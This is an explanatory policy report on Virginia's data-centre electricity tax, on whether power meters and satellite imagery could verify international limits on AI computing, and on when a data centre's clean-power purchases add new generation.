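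A flat rate is easier to administer and harder to avoid than one with exemptions. Donnellan notes that taxing self-supplied power stops operators from avoiding the charge by moving generation behind the meter. An exemption for clean power would require the Commission to decide which power was clean, and an operator could claim the exemption just by buying the output of an old solar farm. Aton (2026) reports in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* that Virginia was also due to rejoin a regional carbon market in July 2026, so a separate policy would put a price on power plants' emissions.

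Virginia's rate would be low as a charge for climate damage. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a tax on data centres' electricity would need to be 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reflect that damage. Virginia's 1.1 cents is about a third of that, and the 0.86 cents in the 70 TWh case is about a quarter. The IMF's figure is an older estimate and an average, and the right rate for a region depends on how it generates its power.

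An average rate also charges the wrong amount at nearly every site. Hausfather estimates that simple-cycle turbines emit about 705 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour, so a data centre running on them pays roughly $16 per tonne under Virginia's tax of $11 per megawatt-hour. A data centre running on wind power pays the same rate despite causing almost no emissions, so switching from simple-cycle turbines to wind would not reduce an operator's tax.

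### Peak hours and the grid

The rate also doesn't vary by time of day or season. If an operator moves 20 MW of work from four peak hours to the night, it cuts demand on the grid by 20 MW when supply is tightest, but it pays the same tax because it still uses the same 80 MWh. The rate doesn't vary by location either, although a new data centre strains some parts of the network much more than others.

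The tax revenue goes into the state's general fund, and lawmakers reserved none of it for power lines or plants. Haner objects that the state will have to find other money for the grid. The state has partly done so through electricity rates. Aton (2026), in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*, reports that Virginia's regulators issued an order to the utility Dominion Energy in August 2026 that should shift hundreds of millions of dollars in transmission costs from the public to data centres. Rates are a better way to recover grid costs than a flat tax, since a utility can base them on peak demand and on the cost of serving each class of customer. A data centre can owe both charges, but a calculation of what it pays for its effect on the grid should include only the rates.

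### AI and the customers of data centres

The definition of a data centre does not mention AI. A building full of accelerators is taxed at the same rate as one that stores bank records, so the state does not have to decide which computing is AI, and the revenue does not show how much of the computing is AI. This hardly matters for a budget measure, but a government that wanted to charge AI developers in particular would need information that Virginia does not collect.

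Developers may still pay the tax, because the account holder can pass it on to tenants and a cloud company can raise its prices. The National Law Review advises owners, operators and tenants to include the cost in leases, operating agreements and financing. Donnellan expects colocation companies to review their sub-metering and their customers' audit rights, since a tenant charged for its share will want to check the calculation.

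Spanberger says the tax will make the industry pay its fair share and "does not drive up costs for Virginia families". Data centres' customers are spread around the world, so people outside Virginia would probably pay most of any price increase. The increase would also be small, at less than two cents an hour for an H100.

### The exemption that lawmakers kept

The equipment exemption saves the industry more than the electricity tax costs it. Operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal 2025, which saved them about $1.94 billion in sales tax. The most Virginia can keep from the electricity tax is less than a third of that saving. The campaign group Clean Virginia (2026) welcomed the new revenue but called the budget a missed opportunity to make data centres pay their fair share.

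Donnellan warns against comparing the two figures too directly. Operators reported the savings themselves, and the total includes local as well as state taxes and varies with construction. State finance staff forecast a lower cost of $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 and up to $1.79 billion by 2032, according to Virginia Business. The tax would recover about 46% of the cost forecast for 2027.

The exemption also attracts investment that generates other tax revenue. In 2024 Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that the state gained about 48 cents in additional revenue for each dollar it gave up through the exemption. If that ratio still holds, the $1.3 billion exemption has a net cost of about $680 million, and the electricity tax nearly covers it. It may not hold, because the industry has changed a great deal since fiscal 2023, when operators saved only $929 million.

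There was also a legal argument for keeping the exemption. Operators qualify by signing an agreement with the state's economic development authority, and the exemption runs to 2035, with extensions to 2050 for the largest investors. According to Aton, Spanberger and House leaders argued that repeal would break a contract; the electricity tax left the agreements unchanged.

The exemption lowers an operator's cost of buying equipment, while the tax raises the cost of running it. Together they favour new hardware, because a company that replaces its chips often and runs them efficiently gets more from the exemption and pays less tax per unit of computing.

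### From feasibility to behaviour

Virginia has shown that a state can introduce this kind of tax quickly. Lawmakers passed it on 22 June, it took effect nine days later, and money arrived in September. This was possible because utilities already had meters, accounts and billing systems, and the Commission already had rules for a similar tax. A state without a similar tax already in place would need longer. Virginia first collected $26 million, compared with the $100 million expected, which is a reason for other states not to rely on the first few months' revenue.

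The evidence is much weaker for self-supplied power. Virginia legally requires operators to report it, which few governments do, but the monthly revenue figures combine it with utility sales. Judging whether this part of the tax works would require the Commission to publish how many operators file returns, how much electricity they declare and how often the environmental department finds a discrepancy.

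The tax could also provide a measure of how much electricity data centres use. Because the rate is flat, dividing revenue by 1.1 cents gives their total consumption, including self-supplied power if operators declare it. Once payments settle into a monthly pattern, Virginia will have a measured total, which the United States as a whole still lacks. The general-fund figure stops tracking consumption when it reaches $600 million, so the Commission would also need to publish any revenue above that amount.

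Four months of revenue cannot show whether operators use less electricity, build elsewhere or change their source of power. The tax does increase the incentive to save electricity. For an operator that pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power, the 1.1-cent tax adds 22% to the value of each kilowatt-hour saved. At a site with 100 MW of IT load, cutting the PUE from 1.2 to 1.15 saves 5 MW, which is worth about $2.2 million a year in electricity and $480,000 in tax, so most of the incentive existed before the tax.

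Haner doubts that $600 million a year, spread over so many data centres, will slow the industry's growth. He is probably right about sites already built or under construction, whose owners have spent far more on chips than they will pay in tax. Decisions about new sites are harder to predict, because a data centre that opens in 2028 may never pay the tax if the tax expires on schedule, or may pay a higher one if lawmakers extend it. To measure the tax's effect, researchers would have to compare data-centre growth in Virginia and similar states over several years, and separate that effect from those of the new transmission charges and the shortage of grid connections.

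The tax may change the state's behaviour before it changes the industry's. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, notes that Virginia is using the revenue to reduce insurance costs for about 200,000 residents, which could give the state a financial interest in more data centres. Below the cap, each additional 100 MW site running steadily brings the state $9.6 million a year. Once the cap is reached, new sites add no revenue from this tax, so the cap limits both the industry's bill and the state's interest in growth. If lawmakers raise or remove the cap when the tax comes up for renewal, the state's interest will grow with every new connection.

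## Can power readings check a limit on AI computing?

Virginia only has to know how much electricity a data centre used. An agreement to limit AI computing, whether between countries or companies, would place greater demands on the same meters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such international agreements, or for ways to enforce them, all meant to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced AI.

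Inspectors would have to find large undeclared sites, confirm that each declared site was the size its owner stated, and work out the most computation that could have run there. Power evidence helps most with finding and sizing sites, because the equipment that delivers hundreds of megawatts and removes the heat is bulky and takes months to build. Working out the computation is harder, since operations per kilowatt-hour vary widely with the chips, the number format and utilisation.

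### Finding an undeclared site

Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres is the best public evidence of what outsiders can find. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers take leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then study satellite images. They look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings of the same design as an Amazon site in Indiana.

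Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that cooling equipment makes large sites discoverable, because massive chillers are hard to hide. The database now has 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

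The missing half is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and many sites below 100 MW are too obscure to have attracted any reports. But inspectors checking an agreement would have to account for those sites too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch and work better for following construction at a known location.

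Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical detection limit at about 10 MW. They cite a test in which an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Cooling explains much of the difference. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and a cluster of them looks odd beside a building as small as a 10 MW data centre. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure is based on one public study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

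Whether 10 MW is small enough depends on the limit inspectors have to check. The proposals that specify a ban on large training runs set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. On H100s with 16-bit numbers, 10²⁷ operations take about 1,200 GWh, which a 10 MW site would need almost 14 years to use. A search that reliably found every site above 10 MW would therefore help greatly in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ operations. But 10²⁴ operations take only 1.2 GWh, which the same site would use in five days.

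Newer chips also allow more computing below 10 MW. With a PUE of 1.2, a 10 MW site can power about 5,700 H100s or 2,300 Rubin chips, but those Rubins do as much 8-bit work as 20,000 H100s.

Electricity records offer another way to search. A utility could list every customer with a large load that hardly changes between day and night. A 10 MW load of this kind is easy to see but hard to identify, because aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills have similar loads. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the EIA has identified 137 of those in the United States alone, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with its own power plant may not appear in the utility's records.

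The search also needs the utility's cooperation, which a rival state could refuse. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, count satellite searches among the methods a state can use without permission. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that both visual and infrared searches could be ready within a year. Infrared helps because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Scher and Thiergart doubt, however, that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. Combining images with electricity records should narrow the list of suspected sites more than either alone, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusually large amount of electricity.

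Records of chip sales can reduce the number of AI chips left to find. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, and they expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw around 1.7 GW with cooling. That would be very difficult to conceal at one site, but it could be split among about 170 sites of 10 MW each.

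### Confirming a site's size

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the site's capacity mainly from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead factor allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

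Most power estimates are only approximate. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true value is usually between 71 and 140 MW. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Its model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

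Independent sources reduce the error. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips, and chose 147 MW. Permits for backup generators can provide another check, although some of the largest sites have much less backup capacity than their peak load.

Substations can reveal more about a site's power capacity than cooling equipment can. At xAI's first Colossus site, the Federation of American Scientists' report compares a new substation with one that the local utility had rated at 150 MW. The two were about the same size, so the new one probably had a similar capacity, and the utility's announcement supported this. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

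Owners may also overstate what they have built. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steelwork still seemed not quite complete. Such exaggeration would matter if an agreement based each party's allowance on its existing capacity.

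These methods can catch a large lie. If an owner declared 100 MW, an estimate of 130 MW from the cooling equipment would prove nothing, but an estimate of 300 MW would justify an inspection. On site, inspectors could replace the estimate with a certified meter accurate to about 0.5%. They would still need images or a physical search to check that no other power line or generator supplied the building.

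Even an exact figure in megawatts does not show how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt. The figure for xAI's Colossus 2 is about 1,180. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing capacity.

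Sites also typically average only 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. Satellite images can sometimes show whether a building is running, but not how hard the chips inside are working. Epoch AI judged one building at Horinger to be operational partly because moving fans had left coloured smears in the image.

### From megawatts to operations

A power reading gives the tightest upper bound on computation when a site is supposed to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an enforcement scheme in which operators would power down any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If a 100 MW site then drew 2 MW, it could be running no more than about 1,400 H100s, even if all the electricity went to servers and network equipment.

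An inspector at a working site has to decide whether the declared work explains all the electricity used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a power trace alone puts only a weak bound on undeclared computation on the Nvidia A100 chips they tested, and that the bound is tighter when the inspector has extra information. An agreement that relies on power readings therefore has to give inspectors other evidence too.

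*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what that evidence could be. Its plan covers only "large-scale" AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s with their cooling draw about 8.7 MW, so some sites running AI at this scale would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

Their plan requires inspectors to verify four things:

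- The operator did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centres or collections of chips remain hidden.

Power meters would mainly help inspectors detect undeclared work at known sites. Inspectors would compare a site's electricity use with the amount its declared work should need. Since this works only if the declaration is accurate, they would also re-run random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Separate tests would check whether the resulting models and data follow the rules. To rule out hidden sites, inspectors would track samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

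Baker and colleagues treat this combination as one of six largely independent layers. Two others are technical: security features inside the chips, and devices that record the data passing between them. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, and having several would protect against the failure of any one. In this plan, satellite images and the use of power draw to distinguish training from serving users are only supplements.

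The plan also treats chips, not electricity, as the resource to account for. Electricity has so many other uses that tracking all of it would intrude on far more of the economy than tracking chips would. The power sensors are there to help account for the chips' time.

Baker and colleagues expect methods that measure chips from outside to suit agreements where "significant error bars are acceptable". Keeping the errors small might take a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Both sides would also have to vet the sensors, because the inspected side would fear espionage or sabotage and the inspectors would fear tampering.

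The layers that rely on people need less new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of similar size would depend on many people keeping quiet. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the research.

### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Power monitoring is deployable for coarse detection, but identifying AI in particular would require other signals and more engineering.

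Physical inspection can also be deployed, but it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous coverage. The methods a treaty most needs are counting operations inside the chip and proving cryptographically how a developer trained a model, but these are among the least mature and still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that secure features in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

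According to Ansari, nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power readings. Even if a test wrongly flagged only 1% of honest sites each month, inspectors watching 1,000 honest sites would get about ten false alarms, and any of them could become a diplomatic dispute. Classifiers that combine power readings with other data have identified training with 95% accuracy, but the operators of the tested systems were cooperating.

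### A tax meter and a treaty meter

A certified meter that works very well for collecting a tax can still be inadequate for verifying a treaty. The table uses the 100 MW site from earlier examples and assumes a meter error of 0.5%.

| | Tax or statistics | Treaty limit on computing |
|---|---|---|
| What the reading has to establish | Megawatt-hours used | The most operations that could have run |
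| Who has to trust it | The operator and its own government | Rival governments |
| What a 0.5% error amounts to in a year | About $48,000 at Virginia's full rate | About 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations on H100s |
| Effect of missing one site | Slightly less revenue or a slightly low total | Possibly the entire violation |
| Time available | Months, since the state can still collect late tax | Hours or days under the strictest limits |

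The meter's permitted error is thus nearly four times the largest training run that the strictest proposal would allow, even before counting any error in converting energy into operations. The same error is less than 0.4% of a limit of 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors could therefore make some use of ordinary meters under a treaty with a high limit, but they would need much better evidence under one with a low limit.

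The treaty meter would need frequent readings as well as accurate ones, because a 100 MW site can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 hours, and a monthly bill would arrive long after the violation. It would also need seals that reveal tampering and an installer both sides accept. A tax authority can usually rely on the local utility for all of this, but a foreign inspector may regard that utility as part of the government under inspection.

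### The case for and against starting with power

Power monitoring is a sensible first layer because most of what it needs already exists. Grid-connected sites have meters, and commercial satellites photograph large campuses. Electricity totals and outdoor photographs also reveal much less than an inspection of an operator's models or code. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' report, so inspectors could often learn of a large new site before its chips were running. They could then send their limited staff to sites where the visible equipment didn't match the declared size.

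Governments might mistake this for proof of compliance. A site can match its declared size and electricity use exactly while training a model that the agreement forbids. Searches for large sites will also miss more training as developers learn to spread it across several locations. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the most advanced ones.

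Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by setting the limit in megawatts instead of operations. Inspectors could then check it directly with meters and satellite images, without having to work out what the chips did. However, a fixed cap would permit more computing every year as chips improved, and more capable models as training methods improved. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold back a given level of capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. A cap on megawatts could help give countries time to do this, provided the parties lowered it regularly and could find undeclared sites.

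## When is a data centre's clean power new?

A data centre can buy all its electricity from a nuclear plant without adding any clean power to the grid. Suppose a region's customers use a steady 1,000 MW, with 100 MW from an old reactor and 900 MW from gas plants. A 100 MW data centre opens and contracts for the reactor's whole output. Demand is now 1,100 MW and the reactor still produces 100 MW, so the gas plants must produce 1,000 MW. The data centre reports that it runs on nuclear power, while everyone else in the region now relies entirely on gas.

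An efficient gas plant emits about 360 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh, so the region's emissions rise by about 860 tonnes a day. They would have risen by the same amount without the data centre's contract, which only changed who could claim the reactor's output.

Clean generation has *additionality* if it would not have existed or run without the buyer's action. A tax or permit rule that favours clean electricity needs some test of additionality, or operators will collect the benefit by relabelling existing power. Meters at a nuclear site can show how much of the reactor's output the data centre took, but not what the reactor would have done without the contract.

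### Certificates, place and time

Companies usually support their claims to use clean power with *energy attribute certificates*. A wind farm's owner receives one for each megawatt-hour the farm generates, and can sell it together with the electricity or separately. The buyer then retires the certificate so that no other company can claim the same megawatt-hour. However, the certificate may come from a plant that is decades old, far away, or idle when the buyer needs power.

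*Deliverability* is the requirement that clean power be able to reach the grid region where the load is. Certificates from a Texas wind farm do little to support a claim that a data centre in Virginia uses clean power, because most of Texas has its own grid with only weak links to its neighbours. Rules based on regions are an approximation, because a congested power line can keep a wind farm's output from reaching a city even within the same region.

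Most companies use *annual matching*, which lets a surplus of clean power at noon cover a shortage at midnight. *Hourly matching* counts clean power only against electricity used in the same hour, so the matched amount in each hour is the smaller of the load and the clean supply.

A data centre with a steady load of 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. It could contract with a new solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day, or with an existing reactor that supplies 100 MW all day.

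| | New solar farm | Existing reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output | 2,400 MWh | 2,400 MWh |
| Share of load matched by daily total | 100% | 100% |
| Share matched hour by hour | 33% (800 MWh) | 100% (2,400 MWh) |
| Clean generation added | Up to 2,400 MWh | None |

The solar farm covers the data centre's 100 MW for eight hours, which is 800 MWh. It sends its other 1,600 MWh to the grid, and the data centre takes 1,600 MWh from the grid during the remaining sixteen hours. These amounts are equal because the farm generates as much electricity in a day as the data centre uses. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) proves more generally that when a buyer's total clean supply equals its total consumption, the expected consumption not matched by clean supply equals the expected surplus at other times. The paper calls the unmatched amount the "timing wedge", and it is above zero whenever clean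 supply can fall short of the load.

A battery can narrow the gap. If it returned 85% of the energy it stored, the 1,600 MWh surplus would supply 1,360 MWh at night and raise the hourly match to 90%. Covering the whole night would take about 335 MW of solar and a battery that could deliver 1,600 MWh. A real site would need more of both for cloudy days and winter.

The example also shows that hourly matching does not test for additionality. The reactor contract has a perfect hourly score but changes nothing on the grid. The solar contract scores only 33%, but if the farm is really new and all its output replaces gas power, it cancels the emissions from the data centre's own demand. The farm cuts emissions much less if the grid already has plenty of solar power at midday.

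### What would have happened otherwise

The amount of new clean power attributable to a contract is

additional output = clean output with the contract − clean output without it

The second quantity has to be estimated, and how hard that is depends on the kind of plant.

Even a new wind or solar farm would have opened without the data centre's contract if the developer had other buyers waiting. The contract may also take the best site or a scarce grid connection from a similar project.

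Capacity increases are easier to assess. Engineers can often get more power from an existing reactor, for example by replacing its turbines, and only the added power is new.

Four American reactors illustrate the harder cases. The planned dates in the table are those the owners had announced by the end of 2025.

| Reactor | Capacity | Buyer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania (renamed Crane) | 835 MW | Microsoft, for 20 years | Closed in 2019, restart planned for 2027 |
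| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | Two electricity cooperatives | Closed in 2022, cleared to load fuel in August 2025, restart delayed into 2026 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Google, for 25 years, with a cooperative taking part of the output | Closed in 2020, restart planned for early 2029 |
| Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 MW, including a planned 30 MW increase | Meta, for 20 years from June 2027 | Running |

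There is a strong case for counting a restarted reactor's power as additional, because a closed reactor produces nothing. Constellation shut Three Mile Island's undamaged unit because it was losing money, and announced the restart together with Microsoft's contract in September 2024. Google's contract played a similar part in the plan to restart Duane Arnold. Neither contract adds clean power until the reactor runs, so a company that counted it earlier would be claiming electricity that had not been generated. If Three Mile Island's 835 MW supplies 835 MW of new data centres, the restart only prevents emissions from rising.

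Palisades is different because no technology company backed its restart. Its owner, Holtec, relied on a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion, Michigan state funding, and contracts with the cooperatives. The restart adds clean power to the grid, but a data centre that bought some of the output now would be taking power that others had already arranged to bring back.

Clinton's 30 MW increase is new if Meta's contract pays for it. The other 1,091 MW is additional only if the plant would have closed without Meta's contract, and there is some evidence that it would have. In 2016 its owner announced that it would close the plant in 2017. Illinois kept it open with subsidies that end in mid-2027, when Meta's contract begins. Xu, Ricks and colleagues accept in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies* that power from an existing plant can be additional if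 a buyer's money saves the plant from retirement.

But closure in 2027 was much less likely than it had been in 2016. A federal tax credit now supports existing reactors through 2032 when power prices are low, and demand from data centres has made their output more valuable. If the chance of closure without Meta was, say, 20%, the expected addition is 0.2 × 1,091 + 30, or about 248 MW, which is 22% of the power in the contract. The 20% is only an illustration. The owner knows the plant's finances best but has an interest in making closure look likely.

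Amazon's contract at Susquehanna is the clearest case of power that already existed. The station was running and Talen had announced no plan to close it, so the contract reassigns up to 1,920 MW from other customers unless it leads to extra capacity or keeps the station running longer.

### What the grid models find

Nobody can observe the grid that would have existed without a purchase, so researchers simulate it. The most influential study is by Xu and colleagues, most of them at Princeton's ZERO Lab. They used GenX to model the western United States in 2030, divided into six zones. GenX is a *capacity-expansion model*, which finds the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and power lines that can meet demand, and then simulates how that system operates hour by hour.

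In the main scenarios, the customers who bought clean power made up 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand, either in California or in Wyoming and Colorado. They followed one of three strategies: annual matching, hourly matching, or "emissions matching", in which clean purchases offset the estimated emissions from consumption. Under all three, they could buy only from new plants in their own zone. The researchers compared each result with an otherwise identical grid without the purchases, and ran more than 600 cases.

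Annual matching had almost no effect on emissions. Buyers chose the cheapest clean source, which was solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. The extra solar farms lowered midday power prices, so other developers built fewer. The plants that buyers paid for were new, but total clean power barely changed, and gas and coal plants ran about as much as before.

Hourly matching reduced emissions because buyers needed clean power at times when gas or coal would have been cheapest. In California, removing the buyers' demand from the grid would have cut emissions by about 0.25 tonnes per MWh, or about 219,000 tonnes a year for a steady 100 MW load. Full hourly matching cut them by more. In Wyoming and Colorado, removing the demand would have saved over 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Full hourly matching saved that much only when buyers were limited to wind, solar, batteries and conventional geothermal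 power, but it saved at least 0.2 tonnes per MWh in every main case.

| Strategy | Extra cost, California | Extra cost, Wyoming and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | $0 to $4 per MWh | None |
| 84% hourly matching | About $8 per MWh | About $1 per MWh |
| 100% hourly matching | Up to $27 per MWh | $6 to $15 per MWh |

For a 100 MW data centre in California, $27 per MWh comes to about $24 million a year, roughly two and a half times what the same site would owe under Virginia's electricity tax. Much of the cost comes from the last few percentage points of matching, in hours when neither sun nor wind is available. Long-duration storage, advanced geothermal plants and gas plants with carbon capture lowered the cost of full matching by about a fifth, and only hourly buyers chose them. Per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, full hourly matching cost $70 to $80 in California and $20 to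 $40 in Wyoming and Colorado. Annual matching cost $180 per tonne in the California case where it had any effect.

Hourly matching does not always cut emissions much in the model. When buyers in Wyoming and Colorado could sell unlimited surplus power, they contracted for more than five times as much wind power as they needed, so that even weak winds covered their load. Most of this wind power replaced wind farms that others would have built, so the emissions benefit nearly disappeared. A rule based on hourly matching may therefore also need a limit on surplus sales.

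Government policy changes the ranking too. Xu and colleagues also modelled a law requiring 80% clean electricity across the western grid, above the 74% reached without it. The law fixed how much clean power other customers needed, so voluntary purchases added to that amount. Annual matching then cut emissions for $10 to $40 a tonne, compared with $20 to $100 for hourly matching.

The finding that annual matching does nothing depends on wind and solar being profitable without corporate buyers. The model included the generous tax credits of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, but in July 2025 Congress ended those credits early for most new wind and solar projects. More of these projects may now depend on corporate contracts to go ahead, so annual matching could achieve more than it did in the model.

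Buyers in the model can also predict demand and weather perfectly and pool their purchases, and the weather data come from a single year, 2012. These simplifications probably understate the cost of hourly matching. Researchers at New York University and MIT have since modelled several years of weather, and NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* describes how variation in the weather affects the cost.

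Other models broadly agree on the ranking. *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, covers regions across the United States and finds that annual matching affects emissions less than hourly matching does. The results vary with the region, the number of buyers and the technologies they may use.

### The case for counting avoided emissions

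If the aim is to cut emissions, a company could try to measure the cut directly and ignore whether its purchases match its own load. The usual calculation for each hour is

net emissions = (electricity used − clean electricity bought) × marginal emissions rate

The marginal emissions rate is the carbon dioxide released when demand rises by one MWh at a given time and place. A company can buy clean power on a different grid from its data centre's, and each grid has its own rate. Suppose a data centre uses 2,400 MWh in a day on a grid where the marginal plant burns gas and emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, so it causes 960 tonnes of emissions. Wind power on a coal-heavy grid might avoid 1 tonne per MWh, so 960 MWh of it would offset those emissions. A wind farm there avoids more emissions per MWh than one on a grid that is already clean, but neither annual nor hourly matching accounts for this difference.

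A 2021 study by He and colleagues compared the three strategies and found emissions matching the most cost-effective. But it treated each hour's marginal rate as fixed, so it did not account for how other developers would respond. The Princeton model included that response and found that emissions matching did no better than annual matching. Buyers again chose cheap local solar or wind, and other developers again built less. Princeton Engineering's *Buyer beware* illustrates the flaw with a California company that supports a wind farm in Wyoming. The farm appears to replace coal power, but someone else would probably have built it anyway.

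That result is less damaging than it looks, because the Princeton researchers required every buyer to use plants in its own zone. They therefore did not test the main attraction of counting avoided emissions, which is that buyers can choose plants where the grid is dirtiest. The method also performed well under the 80% clean electricity law, at $10 to $60 a tonne.

Supporters of voluntary buying also question the models. A capacity-expansion model assumes that every profitable plant gets built, but a real developer usually needs a long-term contract before a bank will lend. In a study of California, the consulting firm E3 (2024) used data on real projects to examine how such contracts affect financing. A paper published by the EPA (2025) similarly warns that findings that whole classes of purchases achieve nothing should be interpreted in light of the limits of modelling. In 2021 large companies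 contracted for 11 GW of new renewable capacity, about a third of what the United States added that year. If even a modest part of that capacity depended on the contracts, they had a substantial effect.

A better version of the method would include the effect on which plants get built. The usual approach combines an *operating margin*, the emissions of existing plants that run less when new clean power arrives, with a *build margin*, the emissions of plants that developers no longer need to build. If the operating margin is 0.8 tonnes per MWh, the build margin is 0.2 and the two have equal weight, each clean MWh avoids 0.5 tonnes. Giving the build margin three-quarters of the weight reduces that to 0.35. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) devotes a separate part to the choice of weights. Xu and colleagues accept that targeting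 long-run effects might be more efficient than hourly matching, but estimates of those effects come from a model, and nobody can audit them with a meter.

Avoided emissions are therefore a reasonable guide for a company deciding where to spend its money, but a weak basis for a tax reduction, because the company would have an incentive to argue for whichever model gave the highest figure.

### The hydrogen credit's three tests

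The most detailed American rules on new clean power apply to hydrogen. A federal tax credit pays up to $3 per kilogram for hydrogen made with very low emissions. An *electrolyser*, which splits water with electricity, uses about 55 kWh to make a kilogram of hydrogen. If that electricity came from gas plants, it would cause about 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, roughly twice as much as the usual method of making hydrogen from natural gas. The Treasury therefore had to decide when a producer could claim that its electricity was clean, and its final rules of January 2025 set three tests.

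- **New supply.** The generator must have started operating no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant. Capacity increases within that period also count.
- **Location.** The generator must be in the same grid region as the hydrogen plant, or the producer must show that the power was delivered from another region.
- **Timing.** Producers can match their electricity by the year until the end of 2029, and must match it by the hour from 2030.

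The 36-month test replaces an unanswerable question about motives with a date that an auditor can check. A solar farm that would have opened anyway still passes if its date qualifies. The Treasury added exceptions for cases where a plant's age is misleading. A restarted reactor can count as new if it had been without authority to operate for at least a year. A reactor at risk of closing can supply up to 200 MW of qualifying power if it meets financial tests. Plants in California and Washington are exempt from the test of new supply because those states cap emissions.

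If Clinton met the tests for a reactor at risk, these rules would recognise at most 230 MW of its output, including the capacity increase. The similarity to the 248 MW in the earlier illustration is a coincidence. A fixed allowance is crude, but it means officials don't have to predict whether each reactor would have closed.

Research on hydrogen supports the timing test, with some qualifications. According to the review in *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025), Ricks and colleagues found that hydrogen produced under annual matching was consistently more polluting than conventional hydrogen. Hourly matching brought emissions close to zero where there was little competition for renewable sites. Zeyen and colleagues found that monthly or annual matching could be enough on some grids if the electrolyser ran flexibly. Most data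 centres run around the clock, so that exception is of little use to them, and hourly matching would be more expensive for them than for a hydrogen producer that can stop at night.

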